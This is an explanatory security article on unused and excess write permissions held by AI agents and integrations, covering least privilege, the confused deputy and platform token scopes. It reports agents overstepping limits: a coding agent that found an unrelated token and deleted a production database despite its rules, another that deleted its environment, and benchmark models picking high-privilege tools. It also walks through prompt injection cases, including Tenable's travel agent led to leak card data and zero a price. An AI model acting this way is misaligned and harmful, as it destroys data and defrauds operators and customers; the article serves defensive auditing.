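# Unused write permissions in AI integrations: how attackers reach customer and financial records through them, and how to audit them

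## What write access an AI integration holds, and how an attacker comes to use it

An AI integration is a language model connected to a company's systems so that it can read or change data in them. Companies use them to answer customers, look up orders, process invoices and update records. Many are agents, meaning that the model chooses and carries out its own steps by calling tools, which are operations such as "update order" that the model can request and ordinary software then executes. To make changes, the integration holds write privileges, which are permissions to create, change or delete records or to trigger an action such as a refund. It often holds more of these than its work requires. Brauchler (2026) writes in *AI Security in Financial Services* that the security consultancy NCC Group regularly finds this when it assesses financial institutions. The extra privileges cause no trouble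 in daily use, but they become a security problem when an outsider finds a way to use them.

### The path of a request

A furniture shop, for example, might have an AI support agent that can move delivery dates. A customer writes to ask for Friday instead of Tuesday. The software around the model combines the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each available tool, and the customer's message into one long text. The model uses this text to produce a short structured request containing the name of a tool ("update order"), an order number, a field and a new value. The model has no connection of its own to the order database, so a separate program receives the request and carries it out. In many deployments that program is a server built to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to a model.

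The program must identify itself to the order system with a token, a digital credential that lets software act in a system without a password. The token usually belongs to a service account, an account for a program rather than a person, and it has a scope, the list of things the token allows. The order system checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers changing an order. Both checks pass, so the system writes the new date, and the model's reply gives the customer Friday as the expected delivery date.

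The order system receives an account name, an operation and a value, but not the customer's message or anything else that led the model to pick that tool. A request to set the price on the order to one dollar arrives in the same form and under the same account as any other, so if the scope covers prices, the system makes that change too. The check works as designed, since it establishes whether the account may make the change and has no information about why. The logs have the same gap. Park points out in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, research from the security vendor TrendAI, that after a successful attack on an agent the audit log shows routine operations, because every step used the agent's own credentials and approved tools.

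### Granted, used and needed

For any integration, three sets of permissions are worth writing down. G is the set that the company has granted. U is the set that the integration used in some period, say the last 90 days. N is the set that its work needs. For the furniture shop they might look like this:

| Permission | G (granted) | U (used) | N (needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Change delivery date" | yes | yes | yes |
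| "Update order" (rewrites any field) | yes | yes | no |
| Order replacements after a product recall | yes | no | yes |
| Edit the price list | yes | no | no |
| Create staff accounts | yes | no | no |

Latent privilege is access the agent has been granted but hasn't used (G minus U). In this example, it covers ordering replacements, editing the price list and creating staff accounts. Excess privilege is access the agent has been granted but doesn't need (G minus N), which here covers "update order", the price list and staff accounts. The two overlap, but a company that treats them as the same will make two mistakes. If it removes all latent privilege, the agent will fail at the next product recall, because replacements are rare but necessary. The company will also keep "update order", which the agent has used all along although "change delivery date" does the same job with less power.

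U also depends on the period. A longer period shrinks latent privilege but doesn't change excess privilege. Logs don't record N, so somebody has to determine it by deciding what the agent's job is.

Agents often use permissions they don't need, because the model chooses which tools to call. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. Each task offered a model three lower-privilege tools and three high-privilege ones, any of which could complete it. The lower-privilege tools at first returned a temporary error, such as a dropped connection. Six of the eleven models used a high-privilege tool before trying all three lower-privilege ones in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for the small open model Qwen3-8B and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made this more common. GPT-5.2 went straight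 to a high-privilege tool in 5 tasks, but did so after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13 and after trying two in 35. The tests involved no attacker, and newer models may well be more careful.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) sets out in full one of its tasks, in which an agent must change a single employee's manager. The available tools range from an ordinary personnel form to one that uses master credentials to alter every directory in the company. Whichever of these two the agent used, a usage log would count the permission as in use.

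Running the service does not reveal excess permissions. If the agent lacks a permission it needs, a request fails, a customer complains and somebody fixes it, but if it has one too many, every request still succeeds. Saltzer and Schroeder made this point in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), where they noted that people do not notice unwanted access paths in normal use because normal use does not involve trying them. Their design principles, which Levchenko (2017) reprints in *Principles* for a university security course, also include the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In the notation above, G should equal N. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted this mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves fewer programs to examine when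 investigating a misuse.

### Two ways in

An outsider with no account in the order system can still reach G by manipulating the model or stealing the integration's credential.

Attackers usually steer an agent through prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the chat. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves it where the model will read it later, such as in a support ticket, an email or an uploaded document, and an unsuspecting employee may be the one using the agent when it does. Tool descriptions can also contain injected instructions. Microsoft, which sells security products, describes an example scenario in which an update to an outside invoice-checking service adds hidden instructions to its tool's description. A finance agent reads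 the new description, and the next time an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent sends the outside service a summary of thirty unpaid invoices along with its query.

Injection works because the shop's instructions, the tool descriptions and the customer's words all reach the model as one text. Developers dealt with a similar weakness in databases by using parameterized queries, which send the command and the user's text separately so that the text can never run as a command. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo, quoted by the vendor ReversingLabs, says that language models have no equivalent, so every countermeasure lowers the odds of an attack without bringing them to zero. Park's results fit that view, since in a test on an agent that reads identity documents, the attack fully or partly succeeded against models from nearly all of the four developers tested.

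An attacker who steals the integration's token can bypass the model and send requests straight to the order system. Tokens are stored in configuration files, in code, on the servers of outside firms that run the integration, and sometimes in the system prompt. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes ranked lists of software security risks, tells developers to keep tokens out of the system prompt and to assume that attackers can discover anything in it, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP.

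An attacker who steers the model can use only the tools on the model's list, and a tool's own code can refuse a request, for instance by accepting nothing except a date. An attacker who steals the token bypasses that code and is limited only by the token's scope. Suppose the shop removes every tool except "change delivery date" but leaves that tool running on a token that can edit the price list. Someone who steals the token can still change prices, although someone who steers the model no longer can.

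A developer may try to set the limit in the prompt instead, with a sentence such as "only change dates". That sentence affects which requests the model is likely to produce, but it removes nothing from G, because the order system never receives it. It also doesn't restrict a thief who has the token, since the thief can send requests to the order system without going through the model. In a prompt injection attack, the model reads both the developer's sentence and the attacker's text, and it may follow the attacker's.

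Prompting a model to avoid high-privilege tools is unreliable even with no attacker present. Parkinson and colleagues reran the ToolPrivBench tasks on eight models, adding an instruction to follow least privilege, a label on each tool stating how much power it carried, or both. The combination did best. The largest gain raised the share of tasks that a model completed without any high-privilege tool from 18.8% to 51.1%; in the rest, it either used one or did not finish. The added text is only a few lines long, and the researchers recommend it as a complement to enforcement, but a success rate of about half is too low for it to replace enforcement.

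### The confused deputy

An agent that acts on injected instructions is a recent instance of an old fault. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates users' code for the machine, kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

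A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy attributes the fault to the fact that the compiler drew authority from both its own licence and the permissions of whoever ran it, with no way to state which applied to which file. A support agent is in the same position when it handles a customer's request with the company's credential. Semgrep, another security vendor, predicts in *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) that agents will multiply such deputies "at superhuman rates".

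In Hardy's account, the code that wrote the debugging output was correct until somebody widened the compiler's permissions. In the same way, a safe tool becomes dangerous when an administrator gives its service account a broader role, and an auditor who reviews only changes to the tool's code will miss the problem.

### What an attacker does with write access

The simplest way to misuse write access is to falsify a value, such as a price, a refund amount, the bank account on a supplier's record, or the email address that receives password resets. Park describes a destructive variant, in which instructions hidden in a support ticket led an agent to overwrite every email address in a customer table with encrypted text that only the attacker could decrypt. This was a research demonstration with no real victims.

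An attacker can also use write access to extract data. Suppose an agent can read confidential tables and comment on customers' tickets, but has no other way to send data outside the company. The attacker can have it copy the data into a comment on a ticket, then read the ticket. Park shows this as well, with an agent that posted a production database's authentication tokens in a public comment thread. A reviewer who thinks only about damage to existing records will approve commenting, because it looks like the most harmless permission on the list. The reviewer also needs to consider who can read what the agent writes.

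The longest-lasting use of write access is to create new authority, such as an administrator account, a wider role for an existing account or a fresh token. Saltzer and Schroeder use "propagation" for the general case, in which someone with access to an object authorizes another to use it. A new account keeps working after the company blocks the injected text or cancels the stolen token. Because one permission may yield others, a list of G can understate what an attacker stands to gain. The reach of a set of permissions is everything it can affect, including through any further permissions it can be used to obtain, and an audit has to work this out separately.

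### Excessive agency

OWASP's name for the underlying condition is excessive agency. In the current edition of its list for language-model applications, from August 2026, the term covers the risks that arise when an AI system receives more functionality, permissions or autonomy than necessary, as SC Media summarises it. The entry in the previous edition, OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, gives examples of each part:

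- Excessive functionality: the company wants an agent to read documents, and the tool it installs can also modify and delete them.
- Excessive permissions: a tool meant for reading connects to the database under an account that can also update, insert and delete.
- Excessive autonomy: an agent deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm.

Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third between the two editions. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vendor's account of the changes, OWASP based three-quarters of the ranking on a vote among practitioners and one quarter on 7,714 recorded incidents, and the two agreed closely on excessive agency.

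Excessive functionality and excessive permissions both give an integration more privilege than it needs, the first through its list of tools and the second through its token. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, treats excessive agency as another term for operating at a higher privilege level than necessary, and its note mentions only functionality and permissions. OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises email, until a malicious message makes it search the inbox and forward what it finds. A tool that can only read mail, a token with a read-only scope, or a rule that the user must press "send" would each prevent this. Of the three, only the read-only scope also limits what a thief could do with a stolen token.

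Autonomy concerns permissions inside N. An agent that issues refunds needs permission to do so, and an attacker who steers it can issue them too, even if the company has removed every other permission. Microsoft therefore advises "least agency, not just least privilege", with a person approving high-impact actions. But Brauchler reports interfaces that show the reviewer one action while the model performs another, and calls for business rules that apply whatever the model recommends.

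Larry Maccherone of Lumenize, whom ReversingLabs also quotes, objects to the whole approach. He argues that an AI system needs a good deal of agency to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting that agency leaves a company less secure. That may be right about an agent whose job is repair, for which N is large, but it gives the furniture shop no reason to let its support agent edit the price list.

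## How unneeded permissions build up

Few companies would choose to let a support agent edit the price list. An agent usually has such a permission because it came bundled with one the agent needs, or because nobody removed it after the work that required it ended.

### Agents that work under a person's account

The quickest way to connect an agent to a company's systems is for an employee to let it act in their name. Many online services support this through OAuth, a protocol in which the user presses "Allow" on a consent screen and the service gives the agent a token, so the user never shares a password. The scopes on that screen may limit what the agent can do. If they don't, or if an administrator copies the employee's role, the agent can do everything the employee is allowed to do, including things the employee has never done.

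Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), a joint study with Cyera, measures how large that remainder can be. Oso sells software that limits what agents may do and Cyera sells data security, so both gain from an alarming figure. The report covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions in business applications over 90 days, and found that 96% of the permissions went unused. It counts a permission as an action on a type of record, such as "edit invoices", so someone who may view 500 sales records and views one has used that permission in full. Counted by record, workers touched 9% of the sensitive data they could reach. About 31% of workers could change or delete sensitive data.

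Much of the 96% comes from people who don't use the application at all. In most applications, only 4 in 100 workers did anything during the 90 days, and Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) describes the other 96 as having working logins but never opening the system. The active workers used 17% of their permissions, leaving 83% unused. The people who connect an agent to an application presumably use it, so 83% is a better estimate than 96% of the share of unused permissions the agent would inherit.

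The published figures are also hard to reconcile. If 4% of workers are active and use 17% of their permissions, the share of all permissions used should be below 1%, not the reported 4%. Both sets of figures can be right only if the active workers have about a quarter of all permissions, or if "4 in 100" describes a typical application rather than the whole sample.

All these figures concern workers' permissions. Oso writes that most companies let agents inherit human permissions by default, but doesn't say how many do. The closest figure it cites is from CyberArk, another security vendor, which found that 45% of enterprises apply the same privileged-access controls to agents as to people. A company can do that and still give its agents fewer permissions than its workers. The sample in Oso's *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026) consists of organisations that already invest in access and data security,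 and Oso's chief executive, Graham Neray, argues that the average company is almost certainly worse off. That is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

Cyera concludes that a company can revoke unused access "without anyone noticing". That is probably true of logins nobody uses, but not of permissions needed for rare tasks such as closing the year's accounts.

In Oso's *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are*, Neray gives an example of an agent with too much access. In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon Web Services used the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a minor bug. The agent deleted the environment it was working in and began recreating it, which led to a thirteen-hour outage. An engineer with the same permission probably wouldn't delete an environment to fix a minor bug.

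### What accounting and payment software allows

A company that gives its agent a separate account can still choose only from the scopes the platform offers. An agent that answers customers' questions about unpaid invoices, for example, needs only read access to invoices.

QuickBooks Online, Intuit's accounting service, has no scope that narrow. Intuit's *Learn about scopes* lists one scope for accounting data and one for payments, and the rest cover the user's name and contact details. The accounting scope allows both reading and updating, so the invoice agent's token could also change the company's books. Intuit lists narrower scopes for projects and custom fields in a newer interface, but these also combine reading and writing.

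Xero, a competing accounting service, recently split its scopes into narrower ones. A user had complained in *Create more granular accounting scopes* that one scope covered both sales invoices and bank transactions, so any program that created invoices also got access to every bank transaction. Xero already offered read-only scopes. When Daniel asked for access that could never write to a live system, in *Grant Read-Only API access please*, another user pointed this out and asked Xero to let staff with read-only accounts connect apps that request only read access.

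Xero has required new apps to use narrower scopes since 2 March 2026, and older apps have until September 2027 to switch, according to its *Granular Scopes*. API Evangelist, citing Xero's announcement, reports that invoices, bank transactions and manual journals now each have their own scope. *Xero Scopes*, a guide from the integration vendor Apideck, also lists credit notes, purchase orders and quotes under the invoice scope, so that scope is still fairly wide.

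Stripe, a payment processor, offers the most detailed permissions of the three. Its ordinary secret key can do anything in the account, including issuing refunds and triggering payouts. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* describes a key that a company can set to None, Read or Write for each type of record, and Stripe recommends this kind for AI agents. The invoice agent could have Read on invoices and None on everything else. Refunds have their own setting, and Write access to them is one of the six Write permissions that Lago, a billing product, needs to work with Stripe.

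However, a write permission covers more than its name suggests. In Stripe's *API permissions reference*, the permission to create an invoice also allows a program to mark it paid, void it or delete it. Similarly, a program with permission to correct a customer's address can delete the customer's entire record.

| | Reading only? | One type of record? | One kind of change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuickBooks Online | No | No, all accounting data shares a scope | No |
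| Xero | Yes | Partly, since invoices share a scope with quotes and purchase orders | No |
| Stripe, restricted key | Yes | Mostly | No, Write on invoices covers creating, paying and deleting |

On all three platforms, then, an integration that must create invoices has more access than it needs, and the company can't fix this by choosing a different scope. The company has to set the limit elsewhere, such as in the tool's code, but a limit in the code doesn't stop someone who steals the integration's credentials.

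Customer-record systems have had the same fault. HubSpot used a single scope for both reading and writing some types of record, and began replacing the last of these scopes on 8 September 2026, according to its *Update your app to granular scopes*.

Developers often request broad access when a narrower scope is available, so platforms are only partly to blame. In June 2026 Offroad, which sells identity security, published an audit of 2,890 apps in the Google Workspace and GitHub marketplaces, covered in Help Net Security's *OAuth marketplace apps keep access after publishers vanish*. The auditors compared the permissions each app requests with what the app is supposed to do, and judged that 677 apps request more than they need. Google leaves some developers no choice. It has no scope that allows an app to edit a spreadsheet but not delete it, so an app that fills in one sheet must be able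 to delete every sheet the user can reach. But Offroad's technology chief, Philip Shteyn, describes such cases as the smaller group. About 90% of the flagged Google apps request the right category of access but too much of it, and in many of these cases the developer could have used a narrower scope.

The audit compares each app's permissions with its purpose, so it estimates excess privilege, whereas the Oso study measures latent privilege. The estimate depends on the auditors' judgement of what each app needs. Most of the audited apps have nothing to do with AI, but the audit found 49 AI apps with broad write access and a combined total of at least 81.6 million installs.

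### PocketOS and the token for web addresses

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, its own coding agent deleted its production database, the live database those businesses depend on. No attacker was involved, so the case shows the harm a surplus permission can do by itself. The main accounts come from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, who blames the company's suppliers, and from one of those suppliers, the hosting company Railway. Neither is a security vendor, but both have an interest in where the blame falls.

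The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, it was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which Railway keeps a database's files. It searched for a token that would let it do so, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent Railway a single delete request. The volume held the production data. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume in nine seconds, without requiring confirmation.

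PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach its services. Crane writes that Railway gave no warning that the token could do more. Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account of the incident, that the token had account scope, the broadest Railway offers. According to Railway's *Public API*, a token with this scope can take any action its owner can, across all the owner's workspaces. So N was two operations on domains, while G was everything the account owner could do. Abdelwahab concedes that a customer who took "the path of least resistance" ended up with more access than the work required.

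Crane goes further and describes every Railway token as "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. In fact, Railway also offers tokens that work only in a single workspace or in a single environment within a project. Crane is closer to the truth about what a token can do within those limits. Railway's dashboard offers no token limited to managing domains, and the user 0xsikipon reports in *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes*, a request to Railway, that even the narrowest type can create and delete volumes. A token for the staging environment would have protected the production database. But if PocketOS needed to manage domains in production, the narrowest token for that job could also have deleted the production volume.

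Crane had given the agent written safety rules, and the agent's instructions told it not to run destructive commands unless asked. Like any rules in a prompt, these removed nothing from G. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of the cause because the model wrote it after the event and it may not accurately describe what led to the deletion.

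The backups also appeared to be gone. Crane writes that Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so one request deleted both, and the most recent copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

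Railway later recovered the missing data, as Willing (2026) reports in *Claude-Powered Cursor AI Agent Deletes an Entire Company Database in 9 Seconds*. Abdelwahab, unlike Crane, explains that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site.

Railway's main change was to add a 48-hour delay to volume deletions requested by programs so that customers can undo them, as they already could for deletions through its dashboard (*Changelog #0288*, 1 May 2026). Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well. Abdelwahab promises to make clearer which level of access each token gives, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* lists a reassessment of token permissions among the planned changes. According to Railway's documentation, the tokens that customers create in the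 dashboard still differ in where they work, not in which operations they allow. The same token could therefore still delete a production database, but the database's owner would have two days to notice and undo the deletion.

Abdelwahab also recommends that agents connect through Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens, lets the user pick the projects, and offers a fixed list of tools. This avoids leaving a long-lived token in a file for an agent to find. An agent can still misuse any tool on the list, so Abdelwahab goes too far in writing that this setup makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

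### Permissions that nobody removes

New features often need new scopes. Intuit advises developers to request scopes as they need them, but each change sends every user back to the consent screen. A developer who expects to add features later therefore has a reason to request everything at the start.

Deleting a scope from an app's request is not enough to remove it. Xero's scopes are additive, so a new authorisation adds to what a connection already holds. Suppose a developer follows Xero's advice and replaces the old transactions scope with the new, narrower invoice scope. New customers grant only the invoice scope, but if an existing customer authorises the app again, their connection holds both, and the old scope still gives the app access to bank transactions. Xero suggests that developers who want to force the change remove the connection, so that the customer has to reconnect.

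A company may also use a broad token because the narrow one lacks a single operation it needs. 0xsikipon complains that Railway's project tokens can delete a volume but can't rename it. An automated deployment that has to rename a volume must therefore use a workspace or account token, and it gets all of that token's other permissions too.

Companies also give integrations unneeded permissions by copying keys. Every permission on a new restricted Stripe key starts at None, but a duplicated key starts with the original's permissions. A second integration that uses the copy then has every permission the first one needed, unless someone removes the extras.

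Shared roles grow in a similar way. In Salesforce, which many companies use for customer records, an administrator can assign users a profile, which is a bundle of permissions. Salesforce recommends keeping profiles minimal and adding smaller permission sets on top, but Cyera found that more than 80% of access in the organisations it examined came through profiles. When one team needs a new permission, an administrator can add it to the profile, which gives it to everyone else with that profile. The most powerful of these permissions, "Modify All Data", lets a user change or delete every record in the system. Cyera found that people often kept it long after they needed it. Most organisations gave administrator access to about 5% of users, but several gave it to nearly 30%. An agent that signs in with one of those accounts can change any customer record.

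### Grants that outlive the project or the vendor

When a company stops using an app, the app's token may continue to work. Material Security, which sells a tool for finding and removing such grants, examined 22,332 apps for *The Access You Forgot You Granted* (2026). The apps were connected through OAuth to Google Workspace, Google's email, file and calendar service, at 21 of its customers. Material Security had recorded no use of 47.2% of them in the previous 90 days, though their authorisations remained in place. Some of those apps may be used only occasionally, but that is a less likely explanation for the 1,064 apps that had once had users and now had none. Of these, 463 held permissions that Google classes as sensitive or restricted, such as full access to email.

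Material found that several customers still had active grants to Clockwise, an AI calendar assistant, after Salesforce acquired the company and the service shut down. The grants included permission to read and write calendars and email. Nobody remained at the vendor to fix a flaw or answer a report of abuse.

Permissions may also remain after an employee leaves. Material advises companies to revoke the person's grants as a separate step, because suspending the account leaves the grants in place. But its summary contradicts this by listing an inactive account among the things that end a token. An administrator would do better to check the list of grants than to rely on either statement.

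Most of the apps in these figures are not AI integrations. Material Security's *The OAuth & Google Workspace Risk Report* identifies 356 public apps for AI and automation, 181 of which held sensitive or restricted permissions. Material first saw 325 of the 356 on or after 1 January 2024, in what it calls a 16-month window. That window would have ended around April 2025, more than a year before the report appeared, so the number of AI apps is probably higher now. Across all apps, the report counts 8,968 grants that allow full access to a user's files.

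Security Point Break's *The app you forgot about is still reading your email* (2026) describes how attackers used a forgotten grant of this kind to move from Context.ai into Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications for other businesses. At least one Vercel employee had earlier pressed "Allow All" when connecting Context.ai to a Google account. The attackers used the resulting token, which still worked, to enter Vercel's internal systems and then reached some of its customers. Revoking that old grant would have closed this route. Someone using the name ShinyHunters offered the allegedly stolen data, including access tokens and source code, for $2 million, but who carried out the attack remains unconfirmed.

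### Tools that change and callers nobody approved

A company can approve a tool after a careful review and later end up running a different one. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to systems built on MCP, calls this a "rug pull". The catalogue includes only threats that somebody had already carried out, either in a laboratory or against a working system. A company that trusts an MCP server is trusting an address or a file location, and the protocol doesn't require proof that the tools there are still the ones the company reviewed. Microsoft's scenario of the invoice-checking service follows this pattern. The agent's list of permissions stays the same throughout, so a review of permissions alone would miss the change.

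An app's ownership can also change. Google and GitHub check an app's publisher mainly when the app enters the marketplace. Offroad's audit found 206 apps whose publishers' web domains no longer worked, and 89 whose domains anyone could buy. A buyer could receive the publisher's email, use it to recover the marketplace account, and take over the app with every permission its users had granted. The audit counts opportunities for takeover, not actual takeovers. Both platforms responded to the findings, but neither treated them as a vulnerability requiring immediate action. Two weeks after Offroad reported the apps, none had changed.

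Some permissions come from outside the company. ServiceNow's agents received permissions through the vendor's default settings, and the Grok wallet gained them through a gift.

MCP servers can also extend a permission to callers that were never granted it. Suppose a bookkeeper authorises an MCP server to post entries in the company's accounts. The server stores that authorisation and reuses it for later requests. If it doesn't check who sends them, any other program that can reach the server may be able to post entries too. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this caller identity confusion in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*. It is another form of the confused deputy problem, and an attacker can exploit it without a stolen token or an injected prompt.

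The university researchers built a program to look for the fault in the code of 6,137 MCP servers. For each tool, it traced the route from an incoming request to a sensitive operation, such as changing a file, and looked for a check on the caller along the way. When the code alone was inconclusive, the program sent test requests. It found that 2,846 servers (46.4%) either lacked authorisation or reused a stored authorisation without checking the caller.

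This figure concerns AI integrations directly, but it counts flawed code, not successful attacks. To exploit the flaws, an attacker must be able to reach the server, and if the server relies on a stored authorisation, a legitimate user must already have granted it. Separately, Huang and colleagues examined 87 widely used projects and found 8 with flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely.

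In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 live servers on the internet, 40.55% of which let anyone call their tools without logging in. Most of the open servers they inspected were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one belonged to a company that had connected its customer-record system for internal use and mistakenly left out the login. Anyone who could connect to it could query more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

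## The travel agent that could change its own prices

A permission that an agent needs and uses every day can give it too much power. Permission to update a booking, for example, may cover every field, including the price. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a test of this. Tenable, which sells security products, built the agent and loaded it with invented customers.

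### How Tenable built the agent

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's service for building agents without writing code. The person who builds an agent, whom Microsoft calls the maker, writes its instructions in ordinary language and picks its tools from a menu. Tenable's researchers used it to make a travel agent that handled bookings with no human involved. They kept the reservations in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing company data, and gave the agent three SharePoint actions:

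- "Create item" records a new reservation.
- "Get item" fetches a reservation, so that the agent can send the customer a summary.
- "Update item" changes a reservation, such as its dates or the number of guests.

The agent also had a price list for extras such as a spa day or a private tour. The researchers then added written rules, including strict instructions to verify a customer's identity before sharing information or changing a booking, according to Tenable's press release (in KBI.Media's *Tenable Research Finds No-Code Agentic AI Can Be Used for Financial Fraud*).

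The researchers had tried to limit the agent to showing a customer one reservation at a time. They chose SharePoint's "get item" action over "get items", which retrieves several records at once.

### What the researchers got it to do

The researchers first asked the agent to list its tools, and it refused. They then reworded the request to look like part of the agent's own instructions, a variant of a known prompt injection, and the agent listed all its actions with a description of each. The list revealed an "update item" action but gave the researchers no new permissions. An attacker could have guessed that such an action existed because the agent changes bookings, so keeping the list secret would have protected very little.

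Next they asked for reservations 23 to 25. The agent returned all three, including the customers' card details. According to Tenable, a straightforward request was enough. "Get item" fetches one record per run, so the agent ran it once for each number and put the results in a single message. Nothing limited how often the agent could run the action, and nothing outside the prompt checked whether the person asking had made the booking. The agent also had access to card details, which a trip summary doesn't require.

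Finally, they used another prompt injection to have the agent run "update item" and change the price from $1,000 to $0. SharePoint accepted the change because the agent had permission to edit the record, and the rule about verifying identity existed only in the prompt.

Tenable's test showed only that a customer could change a price in a list. Tenable calls the result a free trip, but its researchers don't describe a payment system. The customer would pay nothing if a real travel company charged whatever price the list contained. The company might catch the fraud if it calculated the charge separately or had an employee check invoices before departure.

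The test also can't show how common such agents are, since the researchers decided what to store and which actions to allow. Tenable gives no success rate for its prompts, and it ends the article by promoting a product for securing AI systems. A newer model might more often refuse to set a price to zero, but it would still have permission to change prices.

### Why a review of actions would have missed it

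The agent had to write to the reservation record, because customers change their plans. It didn't need to write whatever price a customer asked for. Whether a reviewer notices the difference depends on how finely they divide the permissions:

| Level of review | Permission | Used in normal work? | Needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Write to reservations | Yes | Yes |
| Action | "Update item" | Yes | Yes |
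| Field | Change the travel dates | Yes | Yes |
| Field | Change the number of guests | Yes | Yes |
| Field | Set the price to any amount | No | No |

A reviewer who lists tables or actions finds no surplus, because the agent uses and needs every one the company granted (G, U and N are identical). The surplus appears only when the reviewer lists fields. Usage logs won't show it if they record that "update item" ran on reservation 24 but not which field changed.

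Even a list of the fields an agent may write to can be too coarse. The price should rise when a customer adds a spa day, but the agent doesn't need write access to the price field, because ordinary software can calculate the new price from the price list without taking a figure from the model. A reviewer who looks only at which fields have to change might grant that access by mistake. Tenable advises companies to limit write access to specific values or fields.

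"Create item" may have had the same fault. A new reservation needs a price too, and if the model supplies it, a customer could book at $0 from the start. Tenable doesn't report testing this.

The settings in Microsoft's *Connector action control* also work at the level of actions, letting administrators allow or block individual actions in many connectors, the components that link Copilot Studio to other services. The settings don't apply to connectors that Microsoft classes as unblockable, including SharePoint's. Even if they did apply to SharePoint, an administrator could only block "update item", which would stop customers from changing their dates, or allow it, which would leave the price open to change.

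In June 2026 Microsoft expanded these controls with policies that limit agents to approved connectors, actions and MCP servers, according to ERP Today's *Microsoft Power Platform Narrows the Access Gap for ERP Agents*. That month it also began previewing an inventory of the connector operations each agent uses. These additions would help a reviewer find an agent with an action it doesn't need, such as deleting reservations. Tenable's agent would still pass such a review, because all three of its actions match tasks in its job description.

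News reports disagreed about where the fault lay. Ynetnews' *Free flights, leaking credit card data* called it a critical vulnerability in the Copilot Studio platform. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* blamed the way the agent interprets language and its overly broad update permissions, rather than the platform's code. Petri's account fits the test better, since the researchers did not break into anything and used only actions they had given the agent. The platform still matters because it lets people with no security training decide what an agent can do. Ynetnews notes that people who build such agents may not see how much access they have granted.

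### An action that changes only the dates

A safer agent would have an action that accepts a booking number and new dates and nothing else. In Copilot Studio, a maker can build one as a workflow, a fixed series of steps that the agent can call as a tool. Microsoft's *Add Copilot Studio workflows as tools to agents* explains that the maker defines the tool's inputs. The travel company's version could work like this:

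1. The customer signs in, and the login system supplies their user ID.
2. The model takes the booking number and the new dates from the conversation and passes them to the workflow.
3. The workflow looks up the booking and compares its owner with the user ID. If they differ, it stops.
4. The workflow checks that the dates are valid and available, then writes them to the booking.
5. The billing software works out the new price from the price list.

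A dishonest customer can use this tool only to move their own trip. An attacker might still persuade the model to try to set the price to zero, but the tool has no input for a price. If the model passes another customer's booking number, the workflow stops at the third step.

The third step works only if the customer's ID comes from the login system. Copilot Studio sets each input to "Dynamically fill with AI" by default, so the model takes the value from the conversation or prompts the user for it. If the customer's ID is left on that setting, an attacker could claim to be someone else. The maker has to change the input to "Custom value" and select the variable that holds the signed-in user's ID.

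The maker also has to pick the right variable, and a workflow that checks ownership should compare user IDs, not display names. Microsoft's *Add end-user authentication to a Power Virtual Agents bot*, which uses Copilot Studio's former name, lists test commands that let a tester set the display name to anything. Microsoft blocked made-up user IDs for security reasons.

According to Microsoft, an agent can pass a workflow only numbers, text and true-or-false values, so a date may arrive as text. The workflow has to check that the text is a date before using it.

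The company would need to replace "get item" in the same way, with an action that returns only the signed-in customer's bookings and leaves out the card details. The model could then run the action any number of times without retrieving another customer's trips.

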